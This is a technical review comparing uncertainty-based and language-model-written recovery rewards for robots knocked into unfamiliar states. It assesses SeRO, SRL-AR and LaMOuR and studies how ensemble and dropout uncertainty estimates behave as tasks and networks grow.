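One clear advantage of this target is that high return is closer than familiarity to what makes a state valid. A toppling ant may be in a familiar state, so SeRO can give it a good reward, but toppling leads to poor returns, so the state should end up in B⁻.

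But early in SRL-AR's training, every attempt from the floor fails, so an ant on its side and an ant on its back both have low returns. Until some attempts end in walking, nothing in the loss places the ant on its side closer to B⁺, and the reward's usefulness depends on how the encoder happens to generalise. The reward is also positive and grows without limit as the distance to B⁺ shrinks. If α is set too high, an agent could earn more by staying just short of recovery than by completing it. SeRO's negative reward avoids this problem.

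SRL-AR's consolidation is also simpler. It multiplies the divergence from the original policy by the same constant β in every state, so it pulls the ant towards its old movements even when the ant is overturned and those movements are useless.

### How much SRL-AR improves on SeRO

Xie and colleagues used the same four robots and claim better final performance and faster learning than SeRO. The table gives their returns after retraining. The last two columns are for versions of SRL-AR with only the recovery reward or only the consolidation penalty. The penalty-only version received zero reward in OOD states.

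| Robot | SRL-AR | SeRO | SAC | Recovery reward only | Consolidation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,378 ± 372 | 11,468 ± 765 | 372 ± 453 | 9,375 ± 514 | 2,113 ± 602 |
| Ant | 5,862 ± 802 | 5,479 ± 877 | 151 ± 97 | 4,368 ± 753 | 2,479 ± 866 |
| Walker2D | 3,833 ± 332 | 3,648 ± 412 | 137 ± 82 | 3,814 ± 319 | 1,733 ± 524 |
| Hopper | 3,532 ± 220 | 3,355 ± 378 | 115 ± 77 | 2,933 ± 428 | 2,469 ± 921 |

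The claim about final performance is weakly supported. SRL-AR is ahead by 5% to 7% on three robots and slightly behind on HalfCheetah, and all four gaps are smaller than the spread of either method's results. Xie and colleagues don't state how many runs the figures summarise.

The claim about speed is better supported, but it covers a short period. The learning curves show only the first 40 to 70 episodes of retraining. On Walker2D, returns reach only about 250 in that period, compared with 3,833 at the end. On their conference poster, Xie and colleagues limit the advantage to the early stage. SRL-AR may start to recover sooner, but these curves don't show which method first gets the agent walking as well as it did before the fall.

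The result for SeRO itself may be more useful, because it gives some independent support for SeRO's success on these four robots. Xie and colleagues work at a different university from SeRO's lead author, and the final returns they report for SeRO are 90% to 99% of what ordinary agents achieved under training conditions in the original paper.

The last two columns also help answer the question that SAC-zero left open. SRL-AR keeps between 75% and nearly 100% of its full return with the recovery reward alone, compared with 19% to 70% with consolidation alone. The reward therefore accounts for most of SRL-AR's return, though consolidation adds a substantial amount on three of the four robots. The balance could be different in SeRO because its consolidation penalty fades in unfamiliar states.

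### What both methods take for granted

Both methods start with a competent original policy and a robot that has already fallen, and both need a pose from which the robot can physically get up. If a leg had broken in the fall, the uncertainty reward would still train the ant to move towards a state it could no longer reach.

The largest assumption is that the robot can practice recovering as often as necessary. In these experiments, the simulator puts it back into the same kind of fallen pose at the start of each retraining episode, without any wear. At 1,000 steps per episode, even 100,000 steps of retraining require 100 such starts. A physical ant robot that rights itself has only one successful example to learn from, and somebody has to turn it over again before it can produce a second.

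## Why uncertainty guides poorly in complex environments

The main evidence against using uncertainty as a recovery reward comes from two tasks in *LaMOuR* where SeRO did not learn to recover. As in their earlier work, Kim and colleagues retrained each agent from a state excluded from its original training. One task uses a simulated humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite. The other, PushChair from the ManiSkill2 benchmark, uses a two-armed robot.

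| | Humanoid | PushChair |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Run forward without falling | Push a chair to a target without tipping it |
| Training episode ends when | Torso height leaves the range 1.0 to 2.0 | Chair tilts more than 36° |
| OOD starting state | Lying on the floor, torso height 0.105 | Chair on the floor, tilted 90° |
| Retraining steps | 4 million | 2 million |
| Coefficient on the recovery reward | 0.05 | 0.01 |

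The experiments used five random seeds, and reward earned in OOD states counted as zero. SeRO's learning curves show no recovery in either task. SAC-env, which receives the task reward in OOD states, and SAC-zero, which receives no reward there, also failed. With a reward that a language model wrote specifically for recovery, the agent learned to recover in both tasks. Recovery was therefore physically possible in both, and could be learned in the available time with a good enough reward.

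### What the failures establish

Kim and colleagues attribute SeRO's failure to uncertainty estimates that become less accurate as states and actions become more complex, but they report no measurement of that accuracy in either task. They had tested whether the uncertainty distance reflects how far a state lies from the training states, but only for the original four robots. Repeating that experiment on the humanoid would have tested their explanation.

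An engineer could investigate the failure by calculating SeRO's distance at every pose in the successful agents' recoveries, from the floor to standing. If the distance fell steadily, bad estimates would be an unlikely cause of the failure. If it rose or stayed flat for long stretches, it was a poor guide, although the estimates might still be accurate.

At least two other explanations are possible. One is that the reward was too weak. The paper gives no separate coefficients for SeRO. If SeRO used the ones in the table, a difference of 0.05 in the uncertainty distance changed the reward by 0.0025 per step for the humanoid and by 0.0005 for the chair. Errors in the learned value function could easily hide differences that small.

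The other explanation applies only to PushChair, where the rewards were also calculated from different information. The language model's reward code received extra measurements, such as the distance from the robot's arms to the nearest point on the chair. SeRO calculates uncertainty from the policy's own state, which doesn't include these measurements.

The experiment also covers only one starting pose per task and one estimator, Monte Carlo dropout with a dropout rate of 0.1, on networks with two layers of 256 units. An ensemble or a network of another size might have behaved differently. The new tasks also differ from the old ones in several ways at once, including the robot's body, the simulator and the movements needed to recover. The result is good evidence that SeRO, as built, doesn't carry over to these two tasks, but much weaker evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse with complexity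 in general.

### Detection needs a boundary and guidance needs an order

A detector only has to separate OOD states from familiar ones and doesn't have to rank the OOD states. A score of 1 in every OOD state and 0 in every familiar state would make a perfect detector. But if the recovery reward were the negative of that score, the fallen humanoid would get −1 for every pose on the floor, with no indication of which pose is closer to standing.

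A signal that guides the robot also has to improve along the way back, which requires much more precision than detecting OOD states. Suppose the true distance falls from 0.9 to 0.2 over 20 equal moves, or 0.035 per move, and each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.05. Estimates in OOD states are then at least 0.15, so if familiar states score below 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 separates the two without error. But the errors in two neighbouring states can differ by as much as 0.1, nearly three times the true gap between them, so many moves towards standing could look like moves away from it.

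An uncertainty estimator can reach a perfect AUC of 1 for detecting OOD states while ordering those states at random, because AUC compares OOD states only with familiar ones. Good detection results are therefore no evidence that the estimator can guide an agent back to familiar states.

Some engineers use uncertainty only to detect out-of-distribution states. In *SEVI* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning on real robots, epistemic uncertainty triggers a separate recovery policy. The reward for training that policy depends only on risk, as predicted by a network called a safety critic. However, the method needs a human operator to demonstrate recovery, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for inserting a USB plug with a physical robot.

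### A route that gets worse before it gets better

Even accurate uncertainty estimates can rank states in an unhelpful order. For example, a humanoid lying on the floor might have an uncertainty distance of 0.90. Pushing itself up on its hands raises the distance to 0.95, and kneeling then lowers it to 0.93. One more move brings it to a familiar standing pose. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a half-risen body may be even less like running than a body at rest.

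Under SeRO's reward, with λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and a reward of zero once the robot stands, the discounted totals are:

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Keep lying still | −90.00 |
| Push up, then fall back and stay down | −90.05 |
| Push up and kneel, then fall back and stay down | −90.08 |
| Push up, kneel and stand | −1.87 |

As with the ant, returning is by far the best choice. But until the robot first stands up, it has experienced only the first three outcomes. The first useful move reduces its reward by 0.05, and of these attempts, the one that gets furthest has the lowest total reward.

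This penalty would hardly matter once the robot had a few successes to learn from, because trying is better on average than lying still even if only about one in 1,100 attempts that reach the kneeling pose ends in standing. But the first success is hard to find. If random movement completes each of the three moves one time in 100, only one attempt in a million ends in standing.

If the distances had been 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, each move would have brought an immediate improvement, and the robot could have learned the moves one at a time, with roughly 100 attempts for each. A misordered signal therefore does the most damage when recovery takes a long sequence of moves that the robot rarely completes by chance. This may partly explain why SeRO worked for an ant that could flip over by striking the floor with its legs but failed for a humanoid that had to push up, bend a knee and stand.

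### Flat signals and irrelevant features

Two other mechanisms follow from how SeRO calculates its distance. Neither has been measured on the humanoid or the chair, so their role in the failures is an inference.

The distance can stop changing far from the training data, because it stays at 1 whenever every feature exceeds its recorded maximum. The humanoid would then not reduce the distance by moving from its back to its hands and knees.

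The uncertainty distance can also change for reasons that have little to do with recovery. Suppose one feature reflects the chair's tilt and nine reflect the position of the arms. With the chair on the floor, the chair feature has an uncertainty of 0.9 and each arm feature has 0.2, which gives a distance of 0.43. When the robot has lifted the chair halfway, the chair feature's uncertainty has dropped to 0.5, but each arm feature's has risen to 0.5 because the arms are in positions they never took while pushing. The distance rises to 0.50, so SeRO penalizes the robot for lifting the chair.

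A more accurate estimator wouldn't fix this, because the arms really are in unfamiliar positions. It also wouldn't help the robot reach the chair. The chair doesn't move until an arm touches it, and moving closer may not make the situation any more familiar. Kim and colleagues noticed a similar problem with one of the rewards from their language model, which scored only the chair's tilt. They expected it to be hard to learn from because the robot would first have to reach the chair by chance.

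### Randomness mistaken for ignorance

Measurements also support other mechanisms, though they come from different systems. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model for robots that act from camera images. A world model is a network that compresses each image into a short code and predicts how an action will change that code. They added a safety filter that overrides an action if it could lead to a known type of failure or to a situation in which the model's predictions are too uncertain.

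The filter needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty that ignores randomness. Ordinary ensemble disagreement is imperfect here. When outcomes are noisy, each network fits a limited amount of data slightly differently, so the average predictions differ even in familiar situations. Seo and colleagues instead have each of K networks predict a full probability distribution p_k and calculate

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

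where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread within each one.

Suppose two networks predict the ant's forward speed with bell-shaped distributions whose means are 0.10 apart. The variance of the means is 0.0025 no matter how uncertain each network is about the outcome. If each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.01, they hardly overlap and u is 0.69. If the standard deviation is 0.5, they are almost the same and u is 0.005.

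Seo and colleagues compared the two measures on a simulated arm that must pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. They tested each version from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
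| Known failures and entropy measure | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The variance filter had about as few failures as the entropy filter, but it stopped the robot so often that more than a quarter of the attempts ran out of time. The robot succeeded less often with the variance filter than with no filter.

The choice of measure mattered much less on a simple simulated car, whose true state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. Filters based on variance and on the entropy measure classified the car's states as safe or unsafe with balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.94. The two tests use different scores, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that some weaknesses in an estimator show up only in harder environments.

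Randomness is an unlikely explanation for SeRO's failures, however, because the encoder to which SeRO applies dropout doesn't predict outcomes at all.

The entropy measure can also be good at detecting unfamiliar states but poor at guiding an agent back from them. With K networks that predict equally wide distributions, u can't exceed the natural logarithm of K, which is 0.69 for two networks. In the speed example, where the standard deviation is 0.01, u already reaches this ceiling when the means are 0.10 apart, and it would be the same if they were 1.0 apart. A filter that only checks whether u is above a threshold would still work, but an agent well outside the familiar region couldn't use u to tell which way to move.

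### Unfamiliar situations that look familiar

A network can also produce an ordinary-looking prediction for an unfamiliar situation. On the simulated car, Seo and colleagues found that when the world model predicted the result of driving into a region missing from its training data, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image.

After training on data that contained no unsafe states, the filter recognised only 56% of unsafe states when it judged familiarity by how common the model's code was, but 95% when it applied the entropy measure to the code and the action together. SeRO could have a similar problem if the encoder it inherits from a running policy gives fallen and upright poses similar features, but nobody has tested this on the humanoid.

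Low uncertainty can also be correct and still mislead the agent, as with the toppling ant, whose state is familiar but not valid.

### What safety filters show about scaling

The block-pulling results are serious evidence against the claim that uncertainty is useless in complex environments. Seo and colleagues also tested their filter on a physical arm that plays Jenga, using two cameras and a world model trained on 720 recorded attempts. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and fewer ended in failure with this filter than with one that considered only known failures. Epistemic uncertainty can evidently mark a useful boundary in a task with images and real contact, but the boundary has to be placed carefully. On the simulated car, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

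But these experiments test prevention. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation, which rules out someone knocking the ant over.

The filter's objective is also unsuitable for finding a way back. It scores each state by a safety margin and chooses actions that keep the worst future margin as high as possible. For uncertainty u and threshold ε, this margin is proportional to ε − u. With ε = 0.5, the humanoid in the earlier example has a margin of −0.40 while lying down, −0.45 on its hands and −0.43 on its knees. Its worst margin is −0.40 if it stays down and −0.45 if it gets up, so lying still is the best choice by this objective, even for an agent that already knows how to stand. SeRO adds up rewards over time, so it at least favours the way back once the agent has found it.

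### An audit of predicted risk in games

Another way to judge learned uncertainty is to compare it with actual outcomes. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) does this for distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network predicts the probability distribution of the return instead of only its average. The audit tests whether the predicted spread of returns matches the real randomness of the game. Because it does not test epistemic uncertainty, it is only indirect evidence about rewards like SeRO's.

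Prasad looked for states in which the network predicted a trade-off in risk between its two best actions. For example, one action might have a higher worst-case return but a lower best-case return than the other. He then restarted the game from each of these states 2,000 times per action and compared the predicted returns with the real ones. The main test covered 33 agents, trained with three algorithms on small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix.

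Among the top 2% of predicted trade-offs, the audit refuted between 40% and 95%, depending on the game and the algorithm, and confirmed none after correction for multiple tests. The errors also followed no useful pattern. For one algorithm, the audit refuted 79% of the strongest predictions, and it refuted 81% when Prasad shuffled the predictions among the states.

Some of the clearest errors occurred in Breakout after the ball was lost. All 2,000 continuations gave the same return, but the network still predicted a difference in risk between the actions. An agent presumably loses the ball many times during training, so states in which it can no longer save the ball are probably familiar.

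To check the method, Prasad built a simple corridor game in which the agent can see the size of each gamble. In this game, the audit confirmed 97% of the predictions it tested, and predicted trade-offs correlated with real ones at 0.92. The same type of network can therefore learn to rank risks when they are simple and visible.

The usual fixes did little in the Atari-style games. An ensemble of five networks reduced the share of refuted predictions from 95% to 81% in Breakout, 100% to 98% in Seaquest, and 95% to 57% in Asterix. Rescaling the predictions to fit the true values avoided refutation only by shrinking the strongest predictions until they no longer indicated any real trade-off.

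An agent's score was unrelated to the quality of its risk predictions. This is the most relevant finding for recovery because it means that good performance by the original policy doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty inside its network is meaningful.

The audit doesn't show that predictions get worse as environments become more complex. On the full Atari games, Prasad tested only one pretrained agent per game. The audit refuted all 14 of the strongest predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, where most of the predicted trade-offs were too small to disprove. These agents had also trained without the randomness that Prasad added to the games for the audit.

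### Rescaling ensemble disagreement

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, tries to make ensemble disagreement comparable across tasks. UNIQ is an offline reinforcement learning method that estimates values more cautiously where several value networks disagree. A disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another, so UNIQ divides the disagreement σ(s) by a typical prediction error:

$$u(s) = \frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q + \varepsilon}$$

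Here q̂ is roughly the 90th percentile of the networks' errors on held-out data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. UNIQ sets q̂ by conformal prediction, but its guarantee covers the prediction errors, not the disagreement, so Upadhyay describes q̂ as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for individual states.

This rescaling can make a threshold easier to transfer between tasks, but it can't correct how the states are ranked by uncertainty, because q̂ is the same for all of them. Suppose the raw disagreement is 0.450 when the humanoid is lying down, 0.475 when it is on its hands and 0.465 when it is on its knees. With q̂ = 0.5, the rescaled values are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.93, so uncertainty still increases when the humanoid makes its first move towards standing.

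UNIQ's experiments also provide no evidence about complex environments or about recovery. They use nine datasets from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, three of the robots on which SeRO works. UNIQ's average score was 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it extends.

It isn't clear that the disagreement signal produced this gain. In a smaller test on four datasets with one random seed, the full method scored 59.4. A version with one network at each level, so that disagreement is always zero, scored 59.1. Upadhyay calls the second result an artefact of the settings and the choice of datasets.

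The evidence for the rescaling is also thin. The method scored 45.2 without rescaling, but that version used a stronger penalty for disagreement than the full method did on any of the four datasets. With the same penalty, the rescaled method scored about 48. This gap of about three points comes from a single seed and could easily be chance.

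## How uncertainty estimates change as networks grow

A harder environment and a larger network could each separately affect an uncertainty estimate. SeRO failed on the humanoid and the fallen chair with networks of two layers of 256 units, so a problem that appears only in large networks can't explain those failures. Such a problem would matter for large robot policies such as vision-language-action models (VLAs), which can have billions of parameters.

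### Averages of many networks agree with each other

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) describes how ensemble disagreement can vanish as models grow and calls this *epistemic uncertainty collapse*. The clearest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

Suppose an engineer trains many networks separately, sorts them into groups, and averages the predictions within each group. If single networks' predictions of the overturned ant's speed have a variance of 0.185, the averages for groups of ten have a variance of 0.0185, and those for groups of 1,000 have a variance of 0.000185. The averages for the largest groups are almost identical, although none of the networks has learned anything new about overturned ants.

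The disagreement still exists, but it is now inside the groups. Kirsch writes this as

$$I(Y;\text{network}) = I(Y;\text{group}) + I(Y;\text{network}\mid\text{group})$$

where Y is the prediction and I is an entropy measure of disagreement similar to the one Seo and colleagues used. Comparing only the groups' averages leaves out the last term.

In a small experiment, Kirsch fitted ten groups of networks to four points from a sine curve and increased the group size from 1 to 64. Disagreement between the groups shrank, even far from the data. Kirsch then divided 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, disagreement on images unlike the training data fell sharply, and detection of those images slowly got worse. Some of this may be due to having fewer groups to compare, since the measure's maximum possible value drops from 3.18 for 24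 groups to 0.69 for two. The sine experiment doesn't have this problem because it always used ten groups.

### Averaging inside a single network

Kirsch's *implicit ensembling* hypothesis is that a wide network acts somewhat like an ensemble, because a wide layer adds up contributions from many units much as an ensemble averages many predictions. An engineer who trains ten wide networks might therefore be comparing ten averages.

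Kirsch tested ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, making the hidden layers up to 64 times as wide. The wider networks disagreed less on both the digits and unfamiliar images of clothing and house numbers, while accuracy barely changed. But the ensembles got slightly better at telling digits from clothing, because disagreement fell most on the digits. This result may depend on the dataset, since Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found that similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, became much worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they grew.

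If lower disagreement makes a recovery reward ten times smaller everywhere, an engineer can multiply the reward by ten. SeRO does something similar automatically when it divides each variance by the largest one recorded. Lower disagreement becomes a problem when it shrinks more in some OOD states than in others, because the reward may then rank those states in the wrong order. Kirsch's experiments don't test whether this happens.

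Kirsch also tried to recover the lost disagreement from a single wide network. The method learns ten masks, each of which switches off some rows and columns of the weight matrices to leave a smaller network. Training rewards differences between the masks while keeping each smaller network accurate. The ten extracted networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks.

This fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. Training rewards differences between the masks, so it could create disagreement as well as reveal it. The extracted ensemble was also worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar images when Kirsch scored both by the entropy of their predictions.

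For pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method with no further training. These networks average information from all regions of an image just before the final prediction. Removing that step gives a separate prediction for each region, and these predictions can differ. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising". The predictions might differ only because an object is visible in some regions and not others, in which case the difference would be a poor measure of the network's epistemic uncertainty.

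### Should a larger network be more uncertain?

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose that epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model gets more data and rise as the model gets larger. The second requirement may sound odd, but a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways. They show that it holds exactly for a simple linear model with d uncorrelated input features and n training examples, where the uncertainty is

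$$u = \frac{d}{\sigma_0^{-2} + n\,\sigma^{-2}}$$

Here σ² is the noise in the data and σ₀² is how widely the weights could vary before training. Doubling the number of features doubles the uncertainty.

In tests by Fellaji and colleagues, uncertainty mostly rose as neural networks shrank, contrary to their requirement that smaller networks be less uncertain. They used three image datasets and varied the two hidden layers from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. With Monte Carlo dropout, uncertainty fell in 0%, 0% and 12% of steps down to the next smaller network on the three datasets. With ensembles of ten, it fell in 0%, 17% and 15%. The researchers suspect that both methods sample the possible networks poorly, but they say the exact cause is unknown.

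Their remedy, *conflictual deep ensembles*, gives each classifier a slight preference for a different class. The classifier assigned to class c minimises

$$L_c(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\left[\log P(y\mid x,\theta) + \lambda \log P(c\mid x,\theta)\right]$$

With λ = 0.05, this is like adding one fake example of class c for every 20 real ones. The preferences make the classifiers disagree when they have little data, but real examples outweigh the preferences when data is plentiful. With this change, uncertainty rose with network size in at least 96% of steps.

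But more disagreement didn't reliably improve detection. Averaged over all network and dataset sizes, the conflictual ensemble had 17 times the disagreement of an ordinary ensemble on handwritten digits, yet its AUC for detecting unfamiliar images was slightly lower (0.86 versus 0.88). On CIFAR-10, it had five times the disagreement, and the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The method also requires classes, whereas a robot policy usually outputs continuous quantities such as torques. An engineer could pull each network towards a different default torque, but Fellaji and colleagues leave problems with continuous outputs for future work.

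The requirement is debatable, because a larger network that makes smaller errors should arguably be less uncertain. Judging whether falling disagreement is a fault requires comparing it with the remaining error.

### Disagreement falls, but error falls faster

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) make this comparison in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* for networks that predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. A model's loss L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Some of this loss, E, is unavoidable because text isn't fully predictable. The rest, L − E, measures missing knowledge if the model is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 70% probability appear 70% of the time.

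Combining the members' predictions gives a lower loss than the members have on average. The researchers use this to split the missing knowledge into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{average member's error}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part measures disagreement among the ensemble members, so it is zero when they all agree. The invisible part includes errors that all members share, such as those caused by a network too small to represent the right answer.

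The study covers 72 combinations of public models and a family of small models that the researchers trained themselves. The cleanest comparisons use models from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families that differ only in random seed. Other ensembles pair similar models, such as Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. For the public models, the main tests use web text collected in August 2026, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

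Disagreement fell as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. Invisible error fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. A 100-fold increase in parameters therefore leaves about 40% to 69% of the disagreement and 22% to 46% of the invisible error. The table shows both for the smallest and largest seed ensembles in three families, in natural-log units per byte of text.

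| Family | Parameters | Visible | Invisible | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.047 | 0.534 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.030 | 0.224 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 7 million | 0.038 | 0.692 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 1.28 billion | 0.021 | 0.155 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.031 | 0.300 | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 0.096 | 14.4% |

As these models' errors fall, their disagreement also falls, but it captures a growing share of their epistemic uncertainty. This is much more favourable than uncertainty collapse, but it doesn't fully explain Kirsch's digit networks, whose disagreement fell while their accuracy stayed about the same, although accuracy is a coarser measure than loss.

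Even for the largest Delphi models, disagreement still misses about 86% of the error. The share it detects depends on E, which nobody knows exactly. The table uses a value at the top of the researchers' plausible range. At the bottom of that range, Delphi's share would rise only from 7.6% to 8.7%. The decline in disagreement doesn't depend on E.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examined individual predictions, which are more relevant to recovery. They used a separate, usually larger model as a stand-in for the truth and ranked passages by how much knowledge each model was missing. Among the larger public models, ensemble disagreement predicted this missing knowledge better than a single model's entropy did. Specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, produced more disagreement than ordinary web text, though this too declined with model size.

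### Ensembles made from one pretrained model

Training several large robot policies from scratch is too expensive for most teams, so they usually start from one pretrained model and fine-tune copies of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what shared training does to disagreement, using their own small language models. They trained one model for part of its schedule, then continued training several copies on the same remaining data in different orders. The share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent models, was about

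$$1 - R \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total. Splitting halfway through loses about 63% of the disagreement. Extrapolating to a split with 10% of the training left gives a loss of 82%.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, reduced disagreement further. When the split came 62.5% of the way through training, LoRA pairs had between a quarter and a half of the disagreement of pairs with all weights trained. By the formula, pairs with all weights trained have about 30% of the disagreement between independent networks, so LoRA pairs have roughly 8% to 15%.

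As with conflictual ensembles, it is easier to increase disagreement than to make it informative. Rewarding disagreement during training increased it, but the individual models then predicted worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

The ensembles in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* share their pretraining in this way, because each member is the same pretrained policy fine-tuned with the data in a different order. Two such members detected failures on a real robot with a balanced accuracy of 73%, where guessing gives 50%, so disagreement can still be useful despite shared pretraining. The formula may overstate or understate the loss for robots, since fine-tuning a robot policy usually brings in new data.

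### From language models to robot control

The split into visible and invisible error applies to any ensemble that predicts probabilities, so an engineer could use it for a world model that predicts a robot's next state. But the exponents were measured on text, and there is no particular reason to expect the same values in control. A policy trained by reinforcement learning differs even more from the models in these experiments because it learns to maximise return and its training data changes with its behaviour.

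None of these studies measures whether disagreement ranks a robot's OOD states better or worse as its network grows. The closest evidence is from *Uncertainty Quantification*, which measured the rank correlation between disagreement and failure across ten simulated household tasks. The correlation was 0.71 for a policy with 550 million parameters, 0.53 for one with 900 million and 0.44 for one with 6 billion. This drop may not be due to size, because the policies also have different designs and training data, and the largest also learned to predict video. The largest policy's correlation also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

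### What uncertainty costs at every step

If one pass through a network takes t milliseconds, N passes run one after another take N × t, whether through an ensemble of N networks or one network with dropout. Running them in parallel can save time but not computation. An ensemble also needs N times the training and memory, which dropout avoids.

A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step. Ten passes fit in that time if each takes 1 millisecond, but not if each takes 5. With the ant's 105 inputs and two layers of 256 units, one pass needs only about 92,000 multiplications, so repeating it takes almost no time. A VLA with 550 million parameters has about 6,000 times as many weights. Dropout is also poorly suited to many VLAs because, according to *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it is hard to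 apply to a pretrained model that wasn't trained with it.

The *Uncertainty Quantification* paper reports the extra time per decision on real robot tasks. The method that adds the least time replaces the second network with a copy of the first with randomly perturbed weights.

| Method | Added time | Total, relative to policy alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 251 ms | 2.48× | 0.78 |
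| Two networks | 89 ms | 1.53× | 0.73 |
| Two networks, fewest calculations | 32 ms | 1.19× | 0.70 |
| One network, disturbed weights | 29 ms | 1.17× | 0.68 |

These figures imply that the policy alone takes about 170 milliseconds, so the four-network version can make only two or three decisions a second. VLAs compensate for slow decisions by planning many actions at once, and a failure detector can run once per plan. But a reward like SeRO's requires an uncertainty estimate for every new state. Over a million retraining steps, an extra 89 milliseconds per step adds about 25 hours, and an extra 251 milliseconds adds about 70 hours.

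Repeated passes take less time when they can share computation. In *SentryVLA* (2026), generating one candidate action took 121 milliseconds and generating 20 took 360, because the policy processed the images and instruction only once. In *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), generating four candidates took 2.1 times as long as generating one, or 1.2 times as long when they shared computation. But actions from one policy can differ because a task has several good solutions, so their spread doesn't measure only missing knowledge. Separately trained networks can share the image and instruction processing only if they have the same image and language layers, and dropout passes can share it only if dropout is limited to the later layers.

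Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, estimate uncertainty without a second network. They compare the policy's internal features for a new observation with its features for the training demonstrations. The resulting score is close to 0 near the demonstrations and close to 1 far from them. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time, compared with 38.8 minutes for disagreement between two policies. The method also saved about four GPU-hours of initial training for the second policy.

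On ten simulated household tasks, the score that takes less compute did about as well as the ensemble, with rank correlations with failure of 0.77 and 0.75 respectively. But counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82, so both methods may mostly have measured how much the policy had been trained on each task.

Recovery requires comparing situations within a task, such as two poses of a fallen humanoid, and the scores were much worse at this. After the policy had received more demonstrations, two-policy disagreement had an AUC of 0.55 for separating failures from successes within a task. The best of Keller and colleagues' scores reached 0.61. Chance explains part of this weakness, since about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts at the same starting situation.

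The feature score also flattens far from the data. With a single training example at distance d, it is approximately

$$u \approx 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ sets the scale of the comparison. The score is 0.63 at distance ℓ, 0.98 at 2ℓ and 0.9999 at 3ℓ. As a recovery reward, it would therefore have the same flat region as SeRO's distance at its ceiling of 1.

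## Recovery rewards written by a language model

Someone who sees the ant on its back knows which way up it should be without estimating how unfamiliar the pose is. In *LaMOuR*, Kim and colleagues get this kind of knowledge from a language model, which receives a picture of the stranded robot and writes a short program that scores progress towards a valid state. This program replaces the uncertainty reward from *SeRO*.

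### Turning a sentence into a reward

Language models could already write reward code from a description of a task. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a one-sentence instruction and a description of the environment as Python classes, with the names and types of the available variables. The prompt could also include, as an example, the reward code for the most similar task in a library. GPT-4 then wrote a *dense* reward, which gives partial credit at every step instead of rewarding the agent only when it completes the task.

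Running each program and returning any error messages to the model for correction reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. However, this only catches code that crashes, so it can miss code that runs but rewards the wrong behaviour.

The researchers compared the generated rewards with expert-written ones on 17 simulated manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, agents trained on the generated rewards roughly matched or beat those trained on the expert rewards in learning speed and success rate. The comparison slightly favored the expert rewards, because the researchers had tuned the training settings for them.

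The ant and the one-legged Hopper also learned six new behaviours with this method, with success rates of 94% to 100%, which the researchers judged from video. One instruction told the ant to lie down but didn't specify which way up. After watching the result, a user had to add that the torso should not be upside down, and a new agent then learned the intended pose. Feedback like this can fix a vague instruction, but every correction requires another training run.

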